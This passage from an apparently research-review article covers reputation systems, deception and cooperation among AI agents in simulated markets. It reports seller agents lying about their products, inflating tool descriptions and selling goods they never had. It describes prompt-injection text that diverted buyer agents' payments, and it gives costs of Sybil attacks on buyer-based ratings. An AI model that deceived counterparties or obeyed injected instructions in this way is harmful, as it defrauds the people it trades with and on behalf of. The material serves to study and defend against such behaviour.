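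The proof uses a simple attack in which a dishonest seller creates a false account for every participant in the network and reproduces every link between them. The copy of the best seller then has the same position in the pattern of links as the real one, so a symmetric score must rate them equally. Copying all 122,798 feedback entries on Base would cost about $330 at the typical fee. *MeritRank* (2022) notes that even PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, can't resist Sybil attacks.

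Cheng and Friedman also described how to avoid this problem by measuring reputation from the position of a particular participant. A buyer knows which sellers it has paid, and an attacker can't fabricate those payments. Copies of the network then have no effect on reputation unless something connects them to the buyer.

### Ratings that start from the buyer's own purchases

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to x402 payments. Its system finds other customers of the sellers a buyer already uses, then looks at where else those customers spend money, so no one has to write a review.

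Suppose a buyer has spent $4 with a weather seller and is considering a map seller it has never used. Two other customers have paid both sellers. The larger one paid $8 to each, and the smaller one paid $1 to each. Each payment total works like the width of a pipe:

| Pipe | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Buyer to weather seller | $4 |
| Weather seller to larger customer | $8 |
| Weather seller to smaller customer | $1 |
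| Larger customer to map seller | $8 |
| Smaller customer to map seller | $1 |

The map seller's score is the maximum flow, which is the most that can run from the buyer to the map seller through these pipes at once. The last two pipes could carry $9, but only $4 can leave the buyer, so the score is 4.

Suppose an attacker sets up a false map seller and 1,000 false customers, who pay it a total of $1 million. The money stays with the attacker, so this costs only fees. But the false seller's score is zero, because none of its customers has ever paid the weather seller, so no pipe leads to them. The false customers can create a pipe only by buying from the weather seller, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. If they spend a total of $3 there, at most $3 can flow through them, however many false customers there are.

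The general rule is that a flow can't exceed the combined width of any set of pipes that separates its start from its end. The pipes leaving the buyer are one such set, and the pipes leading into the attacker's accounts are another. A false seller's score is therefore no higher than the smaller of two amounts:

- what the buyer has spent with the sellers it knows
- what the attacker has spent with those same sellers

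The first limit makes the score secure but not very informative. In the example, an attacker who spends $4 can tie with the real map seller but never beat it. Honest sellers tie too, and in the study's tests, several sellers shared the top score for 78% of the buyers.

Ramji and colleagues therefore prefer an amplified version, which widens the pipe from the buyer to each known seller according to the number of connecting customers. With two connecting customers, the $4 pipe in the example becomes $8 wide and the map seller's score rises to 8. The first limit no longer applies, but the second still does, so an attacker has to spend more than $8 to come first.

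### How well it works

The team collected 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, from 16 blockchains between March 23 and August 26, 2026. They calculated ratings from the 90 days up to June 21 and tested them on 813 buyers who paid an established seller for the first time in the following 30 days. The average buyer had 381 sellers to choose from, so randomly guessing which one they paid would be right about 0.3% of the time.

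The next table shows how often each method ranked the buyer's actual choice first, and the cost of putting a false seller first for all 813 buyers, who had spent a total of $41,331. The standard method, collaborative filtering, counts how many customers a seller shares with the buyer's known sellers.

| Method | Ranked the actual choice first | Cost of attack | Share of buyers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
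| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11% |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20% |

Amplified flow is about as accurate as collaborative filtering and 23 times as expensive to manipulate. Weighting payments differently raises its accuracy to 23.6%, but the attack costs don't apply to that version. Counting customers looks very secure in the table only because a few sellers have enormous totals. Getting a false seller into the top ten costs $848 under customer counting and $1,145 under amplified flow.

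Whether an attack is profitable depends on how much business it diverts before buyers notice. An attack costing $8,259 would need to divert about 18 days of the 813 buyers' combined spending to break even. An attack on only the largest buyer could break even much sooner. That buyer had spent $12,612 in 90 days, and reaching first place on its list costs $291, or about two days of its spending. An attacker can also reuse the same purchases. Once the false customers have paid the weather seller, they can pay 100 false sellers, and each of those sellers gets the same score for little more than the fees.

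The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls none of the sellers a buyer already uses. If the attacker runs the weather service honestly and uses it to promote a dishonest map service, the false customers' purchases from the weather service cost the attacker only fees. Plain maximum flow would still limit the score to what the buyer had spent. Amplified flow, though more accurate, has no such limit, so the attacker could raise the score indefinitely by adding customers.

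A second weakness is that Anduin counts every payment as a sign of approval. If 200 connected customers each pay two cents for an invented forecast, their $4 can raise the seller's score before any of them discovers the deception. About half of the buyer-seller pairs in the data had only one payment, so many customers never showed whether they were satisfied enough to return. Counting the days on which a customer paid, instead of the dollars, gives more weight to customers who return, and it raised accuracy to 25.5%, the best result in the study. An attacker would have to wait for those days to pass, but Ramji and colleagues couldn't put a dollar price on the wait, so they left this version out of their main comparison of attack costs.

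The accuracy figures also need some caution, because the team removed payments from a wallet to itself but not payments between different wallets of the same operator. If such payments are as common as *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* found, some of the 813 buyers may have been paying another wallet of the same operator, which a method based on shared customers could easily predict.

The study comes from the research arm of Circle, which issues USDC and so benefits if agents pay each other this way. The payments are public, so others can check the results.

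### What it costs honest newcomers

New sellers, whether honest or false, have no customers in common with other sellers, and their payment records are identical. A method that ignores unconnected false accounts must therefore ignore honest newcomers too. Anduin leaves both unrated. Of the 50,390 sellers in the full data, only 3,649 had at least two customers in the 90-day window, the minimum for inclusion in the tests.

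A newcomer selling two-cent forecasts would need 200 sales to connected customers to build up $4 in payments. Free samples wouldn't help because they involve no payment. The newcomer could also buy its way in by purchasing from established sellers, as an attacker does. Those purchases would work much like the dues newcomers pay in Friedman and Resnick's model.

A new buyer has no past purchases to start from, so Ramji and colleagues suggest that it begin with a list of approved sellers. Somebody has to compile that list, which brings back the central authority that Douceur thought such systems needed.

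Buyers could help newcomers by reserving a small share of their spending for unrated sellers. If that share were 5% and half of the unrated sellers were cheats, a buyer would lose about 2.5% of its spending. But fake sellers cost almost nothing to create, so an attacker could flood the unrated group until 99% of its sellers were fake. Buyers would then lose nearly the whole 5%, and honest newcomers would get almost none of it. A refundable deposit for each new seller would make flooding expensive, but honest newcomers would need the money before their first sale.

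## Dishonest sellers in Microsoft's simulated agent market

A buyer who meets an unrated seller has little information beyond the seller's own description. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how readily AI buyers believe false claims in such descriptions. They built a simulated market in which software handles both sides of every sale, then gave some sellers dishonest descriptions.

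### How the market works

Each customer has an agent that searches a directory, messages businesses, receives offers and pays for one. Each business has an agent that answers questions and makes offers. The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants or contractors, and the market has either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. A typical customer wants crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent has to message restaurants to find out which ones qualify and what they charge.

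The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. They also used three smaller models that anyone can download: GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-4b and Qwen3-14b. They did not use every model in every experiment.

An order counts as a success only if it includes every item the customer wanted and the business has every amenity. The customer's gain is

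value × fit − price

where fit is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, a suitable meal is worth $40, so a customer who pays $18 for it gains $22. A customer who pays $18 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating loses $18. Adding up all customers' gains and losses gives consumer welfare.

When sellers were honest and agents received a list of the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the highest possible welfare. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists. Going from 3 search results to 100 reduced welfare by 65% for Sonnet 4, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 4% for GPT-4o. Large numbers of fake listings could therefore harm customers even if no agent believed them.

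### Which buyers believed false claims

The researchers made a seller dishonest by adding false statements to its description. Some descriptions claimed awards and certificates, some invented reviews and crowds of satisfied customers, and some warned of contaminated food at rival restaurants. Two other versions used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the buyer's software. The milder one told agents to choose the seller, and the stronger one imitated an emergency alert about the seller's competitors.

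The table combines the paper's results with those in Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary of the same research.

| Buyer's model | Response to false awards, reviews and warnings | Response to prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | almost none | almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | little | little |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | little | stronger version diverted some payments |
| GPT-4o | paid dishonest sellers more | all payments went to the dishonest seller |
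| GPT-OSS-20b | paid dishonest sellers more | all payments went to the dishonest seller |
| Qwen3-4b | paid dishonest sellers more | all payments went to the dishonest seller |

Qwen3-14b made too few payments to judge. The paper reports that Gemini's mean payments, apparently those to honest restaurants, dropped to 1.6 out of a possible 3 under the stronger prompt injection. Microsoft's summary disagrees with the paper in places. It says Sonnet 4, rather than Sonnet 4.5, resisted completely, and one of its captions describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini.

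The experiment measured payments, so it shows how much business lies can redirect but not how much they harm customers. A restaurant that claims a false award may still serve the right meal at a fair price.

### The advantage of answering first

Every model that completed purchases strongly favored the first offer it received. Microsoft gives these shares:

| Buyer's model | Chose first offer | Chose second | Chose third |
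|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, but the smallest advantage they found was 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 chose contractors (60% for the first offer against 13.3% for the third). The preference for first offers is clear, but its size is uncertain because each model seems to have made few choices. All these percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 choices per model. If so, Sonnet's 14-fold preference for the first offer depends on a single purchase from the third seller.

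When buyers favor the first offer, dishonest sellers have an advantage because they can promise anything immediately, while an honest restaurant's agent may need to check the kitchen's stock first. Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly every lie but still took the first offer 14 times out of 15, so its resistance to false claims would not protect it from a fast seller who makes an ordinary-looking offer and doesn't intend to deliver.

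A dishonest seller also benefits from using extra identities. If it competes with ten equally fast honest sellers, it answers first about 9% of the time under one name and half the time under ten.

The experiment doesn't show how much quality an agent would give up for speed. The three businesses were identical in a companion test of whether agents prefer businesses listed first. If they were also identical here, taking the first offer cost the customer nothing. When offers differ, a customer who values a meal at $40 and accepts a first offer of $30 gains $10, but would have gained $25 by waiting for an offer of $15.

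A marketplace could hold offers for a few seconds and deliver them together. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) provides some evidence that this would help. In its tests, 28 models chose between complete hotel listings shown side by side, and 23 of them weighed the hotels' features to some degree. The other five, all small or older models, picked the first hotel 88–100% of the time.

### How many buyers must resist

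Microsoft reports that none of the tactics changed any choices by its most resistant model. This protects customers who use that model, but a dishonest seller still wins as many of them as it would by being honest. Lying therefore remains profitable as long as some buyers are gullible, unless resistant buyers avoid or penalize dishonest sellers.

In a hypothetical market, each customer chooses among three sellers. An honest sale earns the seller $4, and passing off poor goods as good ones earns $6, as in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*. If all three sellers are honest, each wins a third of the customers and earns an average of $1.33 per customer in the market. Then one seller starts lying, and gullible buyers always choose it, as GPT-4o did under prompt injection.

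| | Average earned per gullible buyer | Average earned per resistant buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest seller, before anyone lies | $1.33 | $1.33 |
| Liar, if resistant buyers ignore the lie | $6.00 | $2.00 |
| Liar, if resistant buyers avoid liars | $6.00 | $0.00 |

If resistant buyers ignore the lie, the liar always earns more than it would by being honest. If they avoid liars, the liar earns $6(1 − r) per customer, where r is the share of all buyers who are resistant. At r = 78%, this equals the $1.33 it would earn by being honest, so lying is less profitable than honesty above that share.

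Competition raises this threshold. With ten sellers, an honest one wins a tenth of the customers, while a lone liar still gets all the gullible ones. Dishonesty then pays until 93% of buyers are resistant. With 100 sellers, it pays until more than 99% are resistant.

As more sellers lie, they have to share the gullible buyers, while the remaining honest sellers share the resistant ones. If a fraction x of a large number of sellers are dishonest, the two types earn the same when

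6(1 − r)/x = 4r/(1 − x)

At this point, 60% of sellers are dishonest if 50% of buyers are resistant, 14% if 90% are, and 1.5% if 99% are. Each dishonest seller earns more when there are fewer others, and this rare-exploiter advantage keeps the mix stable. Making buyers harder to fool shrinks the dishonest share but doesn't eliminate it while some gullible buyers remain.

Gullible buyers might disappear if their owners noticed the losses and switched to better agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that owners may not notice. In this experiment, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. On average, sellers with the weaker of two models got $2.68 less for the same item, and buyers with the weaker model paid $2.45 more. The median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. The market wasn't designed to be adversarial, so the experiment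 shows only that owners can miss a bad price. A missing delivery would be much easier to spot.

Penalties make lying less profitable than honesty at a much lower share of resistant buyers. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, sellers could back a claim with a warranty. If a buyer successfully challenged a false claim, the seller forfeited $8, turning a $6 gain into a $2 loss. If a share r of buyers do so, lying earns an average of 6 − 8r dollars per sale, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale once r exceeds a quarter.

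Warranties reduced sales of misdescribed goods in that simulation from about 13% of all sales to 3%. They made little difference when the researchers told sellers that a price war was squeezing their profits. A dishonest seller can decline to offer a warranty, so warranties deter dishonesty only if buyers prefer goods that have one. The buyers and sellers all ran on GPT-4o, and newer models might behave differently.

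### Do newer buyers resist better?

In Bansal and colleagues' market, no business entered, left or changed its tactics in response to earlier sales, so the results can't show what share of sellers would end up dishonest or whether dishonesty would spread by selection over generations. All the models tested are more than a year old. Several similar experiments use 2026 models, but nobody seems to have published the same test with them.

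*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson et al., 2026) tested shopping agents on simulated websites that steer customers toward certain products through advertising, search rankings, late charges and claims of scarcity. Each task had a single best product. On the general shopping site, with little reasoning, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 almost never bought it, while GPT-5.5 bought it 12% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 52%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose to 90% when it reasoned for longer. Some of the improvement may reflect better shopping in general, and an agent that resists a website's advertising may still fail to recognize a seller's lies.

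Agents still tend to stop searching early. In a catalog of 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best one 90% of the time on a neutral site but never in 50 attempts on a site that steered it. In each of those 50 attempts, it bought something from the first of 88 pages. When Li and colleagues required it to pin down the customer's request before browsing and verify its decision before buying, its success rate on the steering site rose from zero to 80%. Developers may therefore be able to fix much of the problem by changing how they organize an agent's search, although the same procedure helped a smaller model very little.

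Even a strong buyer needs some evidence to judge by. In *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), ten real tools for collecting data from Amazon or Instagram competed for customers on each of two platforms, and AI sellers could rewrite the tools' descriptions before each of 19 rounds. The sellers' only instruction was to get chosen more often. The buyers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the descriptions.

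All five seller models began to claim that their tools provided data the tools mostly failed to return. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers did about as well as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied one another's claims until their tool descriptions were nearly alike. Buyers then mostly chose whichever tool was listed first, and their success rate on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. Tools that could answer almost nothing went from never being chosen to receiving a quarter to two fifths of buyers' choices.

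The buyers were the same throughout, so the difference came from how restrained the sellers were. Adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools returned made the exaggeration mild even with Gemini, but a dishonest owner would leave that sentence out. Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms publish records of what each tool returns so that buyers could check sellers' claims.

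Unprompted deception also appears in longer simulations. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Petersson and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents running competing vending businesses. Their classifier labeled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, including some from each of the 20 simulated years. Receiving such an email raised the odds of a misaligned reply by a factor of 1.65, which would raise a 12% chance to about 18%. If dishonesty provokes more dishonesty, it could spread even when it brings no extra profit.

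Dishonesty raised agents' earnings in another simulation. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran second-hand markets of 100 agents, then copied each market and gave 20 of the agents new instructions for a simulated week. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of these agents' agreed sales ended with both sides confirming a deal for goods that were missing or in worse condition than described. When the agents were told to exploit other traders, the share was 33.4% overall and 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 per agent to $33, mostly from selling items the agents never had.

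A week may be too short for bad ratings to reduce a seller's income, so the $13 gain could shrink over time. If the gain lasted and the market caught a tenth of the exploitative agents each week, the market would have to take about $130 from each agent caught to cancel the gain.

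## Language-model agents under evolutionary selection

If dishonest agents keep earning more than honest ones, the owners of other agents may copy them. Several teams have simulated this process by having language models, or programs the models wrote, compete for points and then increasing the numbers of the types that scored highest. Many of these teams used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the earlier example: 3 points each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Defecting represents exploitation in these games, although it need not involve deception.

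### Retaliation and its limits

A player who will meet the same partner again can punish a defection. The best-known way is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did last. Let δ be the chance that a match continues after each round. Two tit-for-tat players average 3/(1 − δ) points each per match. Someone who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total, which beats cooperation only if δ is below one half. A player who defects in every other round earns 5/(1 − δ²) and is harder to deter, so cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat only if δ is at least two thirds.

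If δ is 0.9, a match lasts ten rounds on average and the payoffs are as follows.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat earns | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| "Always cooperate" earns | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| "Always defect" earns | 14 | 50 | 10 |

A lone defector among tit-for-tat players earns 14 points while they earn 30, so it dies out. But unconditional cooperators earn as much as tit-for-tat players when there are no defectors, so their share can drift upward by chance. Once it passes 44%, a defector earns more than 30 points and spreads. After defectors take over, tit-for-tat can return if its share reaches about 6%, because its players earn 30 points with each other.

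Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy (a rule without randomness) is evolutionarily stable in this game when future rounds matter enough. Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen later showed that every equilibrium can be upset in the way described above, where a harmless strategy spreads by drift and allows a harmful one to invade. Populations can therefore cycle between cooperation and defection. In an agent market, the drift could come from owners removing safeguards that have had nothing to catch for months.

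### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies, which fix the ratio between the two players' surpluses. A player's surplus is what they earn per round above the 1 point from mutual defection. One such strategy bases each move only on the previous round.

| What happened in the last round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
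| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

In a long match, this player's surplus is three times its partner's, whatever the partner does. A partner who always cooperates earns 1.91 points a round, while the extortioner earns 3.73. The partner could lower the extortioner's score by defecting more often, but this would also lower its own.

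Extortioners do badly against each other. Once both have defected, neither cooperates again, and each earns 1 point a round. In a population of extortioners and unconditional cooperators, a lone extortioner out-earns the cooperators by 0.73 and a lone cooperator out-earns the extortioners by 0.91, so the extortioners settle at a stable 0.73/(0.73 + 0.91), or 44%. (The match with the earlier 44% is a coincidence.)

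Tit-for-tat breaks up this mix. A tit-for-tat player ends up earning about the same as its partner, but an extortioner's surplus above 1 point a round is three times its partner's. Both conditions can hold only if both surpluses are zero, so an extortioner earns 1 point a round from tit-for-tat players, who earn 3 from each other.

Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 2013 that extortion helps cooperation to start in large populations but doesn't last there. The payoffs above suggest why. A lone cooperator earns nothing among pure defectors, who earn 1 each. Extortioners do about as well as defectors there, so they can drift in, and a cooperator who arrives among them earns 1.91 while they earn 1. In very small populations extortioners hold their ground, because earning more than one's partner matters more there than earning a lot. When two separate populations adapt to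 each other, as buyers and sellers might, extortioners also do well in the one that adapts more slowly.

### Short matches and takeover

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes seven tournaments in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a reason for each. Six of the tournaments began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten hand-written strategies and two language models. Every agent played every other in each of five phases. Between phases, the number of agents of each type changed in proportion to the square of that type's score relative to the average type's, rounded to whole agents.

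The next table covers the three runs that differed only in how soon matches ended. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

| Chance that a match ends after each round | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Population in the last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | ten of the twelve types |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | all twelve types, two copies each |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 Gemini, 8 "suspicious tit-for-tat" |

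These chances correspond to δ of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, so retaliation could sustain cooperation in the first two runs but not in the third. GPT-4o mini died out because, unlike Gemini, it did not adjust to the short matches.

Defection has taken over in the final mix of 16 and 8, even though the mix looks like coexistence. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects first and then copies its partner, so when its partner is a model that almost always defects, it does too. The two types behave so similarly that selection can hardly favor one over the other.

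The unchanging population in the 25% run is also weaker evidence of balance than it seems, because the rounding hid smaller differences in score. A type with two copies gained a third only if it scored about 12% above average, and lost one only if it scored about 13% below. In the 10% run, a program that guesses its partner's strategy had grown from two copies to seven and was still gaining one per phase when the tournament stopped. Each tournament ran only once, so none establishes a stable mix.

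One tournament held a losing type at a steady level by reintroducing it. Payne and Alloui-Cros put an agent that moved at random back into the population in each phase, and the population of 24 included one such agent from the second phase to the last. The additions offset removals, since random agents died out by the last phase in an otherwise similar run without replacements.

### Long matches and cooperation

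Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used matches of 1,000 rounds and mostly newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. The same model, or another from the same company, then turned these strategies into programs. The simulated population had 12 agents. At each step, the simulation copied one agent, favoring high earners, and deleted another at random.

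| Starting population | Moves reversed by mistake | Runs that ended all aggressive | Expected without selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | none | 2–27% | 33% |
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 10% | 14–40% | 33% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | none | 12–65% | 67% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 10% | 52–77% | 67% |

The ranges cover the twelve combinations of model and prompt. In ten of them, cooperation was the most common outcome when the three types started equal and no agent made mistakes. Mistakes helped aggressive agents in every combination, probably because one accidental defection can set off long retaliation between cooperators.

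Every run ended with twelve agents of one type, because a type that died out could not return. The runs therefore could not show a lasting mix, but the average payoffs can indicate whether one was possible. In all twelve combinations, a lone aggressive agent among cooperators would earn less than the cooperators, which rules out a stable mix of those two types when moves contain no mistakes. In nine of the combinations, a lone cooperator among aggressive agents would also earn more than the aggressive agents, so aggression should die out from any starting share.

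The other three, all with Gemini models, have a tipping point. With one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive agents earned 1.80 points a round against cooperators, who earned 2.57 against each other. Its cooperators earned 0.99 against aggressive agents, who earned 1.29 against each other. By the balance-point formula, the tipping point is 72% aggressive agents. The runs that started with two thirds aggressive agents were close to it, and 65% of them ended with only aggressive agents.

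### Programs that can read each other

Agents can also show each other their plans before they play. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, agents running on Kimi-K2 wrote programs that received the rival's code before moving. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Each pair rewrote its programs over ten matches, and the researchers used the average payoffs to calculate how each type's share of the population would change.

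The two stable states in the repeated prisoner's dilemma were separate populations, one of non-deceptive agents and one of deceptive agents, so they indicate a tipping point rather than a mix. In the other game, two players collected colored coins on a grid. A player gained a point for taking a coin of its own color and lost two when its rival took one of that color. The plain payoff maximizers eliminated both other types, whatever the starting mix. The paper suggests that tit-for-tat is easy to write as a program for the prisoner's dilemma, while a cooperative rule for moving around a grid is much harder to write.

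Letting the programs read their rivals' code made less difference than one might expect. They examined it most in the first match and much less afterward, when they could respond to what their rivals had already done.

### Larger groups

Many AI assistants may share a resource, such as an online service that slows down when everyone uses it heavily. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users of such assistants. Each user chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be collective or selfish. The model then wrote a strategy for a 20-round game played in groups of 4 or 64.

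After each generation, every user compared earnings with a randomly chosen peer and was more likely to copy the peer's model and instruction if the peer had earned more. Each user's instruction also had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. The table gives averages from the end of 100 runs of 2,000 generations each. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total the group could earn and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
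|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the first game, the group doubles each contribution and divides it equally. A contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups have another advantage, according to Willis and colleagues, because some contain only collective users and do very well. If half of all users are collective, about one in 16 random groups of 4 is entirely collective, while a group of 64 practically never is.

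This is the best evidence of a lasting mix in any of these experiments. If each run of the first game had ended all selfish or all collective, the 40% average would have a standard error of about five percentage points. The actual standard error is about one point, so most runs must have contained both types.

However, the random changes may be sustaining the mix. With 11% collective users, these changes convert a net 0.2% of the population to the collective instruction each generation. Imitation would cancel this if selfish users earned more than collective users by 4% of the possible range. For the 40% mix, a difference of 0.4% would be enough. The mix is therefore weak evidence that selfish agents gain an advantage from being rare.

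According to Zúñiga Bolívar's summary, this research found that newer models make collective outcomes worse. The version that Willis and colleagues presented in May 2026 compares three recent models with each other, and its results differ most clearly between small and large groups.

The size of the whole population can matter as well as the size of each group. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five current models play a game in which six players with 40 units each must together contribute 120 over ten rounds. If they fall short, a disaster may wipe out everyone's savings. Qwen3-235B usually contributed its fair share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. When the group needed exactly one more round of fair shares to reach the target, the model withheld its contribution 92% of the time.

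Suppose five players contribute 20 units each and the sixth stops at 18, with a 90% risk of disaster. The sixth player expects to keep 2.2 units and the others 2.0. If the sixth had also contributed 20, all six would have kept 20. Withholding the last 2 units leaves every player much worse off on average, but the sixth still does better than the rest of its group.

In a population of six, selection therefore favored Qwen. Under this selection, groups at the 90% risk reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if models were picked at random. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, selection favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, because it contributed its exact share and did well in groups without Qwen. The shift from Qwen to Gemini occurred with as few as seven or eight agents. Huynh and colleagues assumed that each new type either takes over or dies out before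 the next arrives, so their calculation can't show a stable mix.

### Bidders that learn to lie

Most of these games leave little room for lying. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) pitted pairs of agents against each other for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder knew its own abilities, costs and schedule, but the client saw only what the bidders told it. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor who knew the truth and counted false claims. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. The table gives the range across six models that were given no instructions about deception.

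| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns that contained deception | 36–64% | 48–78% |

The experiment by Ying and colleagues can't establish their claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, because each agent revised its instructions only once and there was no population in which one type could displace another. Deception did increase during the experiment, from a level that was already very high.

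The comparison with honest bidding is also hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract after revising its strategy under an instruction to be honest. Yet the auditor counted more than five distinct false claims per session from Gemini and Kimi under that instruction, compared with fewer than four when they revised freely. They seem to have deceived in fewer turns but told a greater variety of lies. In a test of whether strategies carried over to nine new scenarios, Qwen won all nine with its deceptive strategy and 67% with its honest one, apparently a difference of three contracts.

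The client never learned whether the winner could do the work, so lying carried no later penalty. A market that published failed contracts might push the same agents toward honesty.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in whether an agent can hold its partner to account and in what selection rewards.

| Experiment | Rounds with the same partners | What an agent can see | What spreads | Outcome |
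|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournaments with hand-written strategies | about 10, 4 or 1.3 | partner's moves | types that outscore the average type | takeover by defection in the shortest matches, otherwise unclear |
| Populations of 12 | 1,000 | partner's moves | high earners | takeover, usually by cooperative or neutral agents unless aggressive ones start as the majority |
| Programs that read each other | 10 per match | partner's code and record | types with above-average earnings | takeover in one game, tipping point in the other |
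| Groups of 4 or 64 | 20 | number of cooperators in the last round | instructions of better-paid users | lasting mix, mostly selfish in large groups |
| Shared fund with a target | 10 | every member's payments | models that out-earn others | takeover only, by assumption |
| Bidding for contracts | one session | rival's statements | an agent's own revised instructions | neither a mix nor a takeover possible |

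Retaliation works best between two partners who meet often. An agent that stops cooperating in a group of 64 punishes all 63 others, including those who did nothing wrong, and can't tell who stopped cooperating first. Conditions such as group size and how often partners meet seem to explain more of the agents' behavior than the choice of model does.

A model's cooperativeness in one game is a poor guide to its behavior in another. Gemini models were the most ruthless in the tournaments, but one of them almost always contributed its fair share in the shared-fund game. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which successful strategies passed to later generations. Cooperation stayed at 80–90% among Claude agents, started near 70% and fell among GPT-4 agents, and was often below 60% among Gemini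 agents. Zúñiga Bolívar reports the opposite order for GPT-4 and Gemini.

### Agents whose behavior never changes

An operator could also influence a population by adding agents that never adapt. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, PNAS, 2026) models this mathematically. Ordinary members of a network either help their neighbors or don't, and they copy neighbors who earn more. Bots placed at random among them follow a fixed rule, and nobody copies them. Neutral bots give their neighbors nothing, while bots modeled on tit-for-tat reward only neighbors who help.

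Let b be the benefit of receiving help, c the cost of giving it and k the number of neighbors each member has. The smallest share of tit-for-tat bots that makes cooperation more common than defection in the long run is

((c/b)k − 1)/(k − 1)

and for neutral bots, this figure has to be divided by c/b. In the paper's main example, k is 4 and c/b is 2/7. Without bots, defection has the advantage. Tit-for-tat bots reverse this at about 5% of the network and neutral bots at about 17%.

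Cooperation peaks when bots make up roughly 40–50% of the network, then declines. A moderate number of bots separates cooperators from defectors who would exploit them. Too many bots also separate cooperators from each other, so cooperation can't spread. The result assumes that earnings affect copying only very slightly, and a stronger effect might move the peak.

The agents in this intermediate share are neutral or helpful, so the model is not evidence that a moderate number of exploiters would be good for a market.

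### Selection on agents in use

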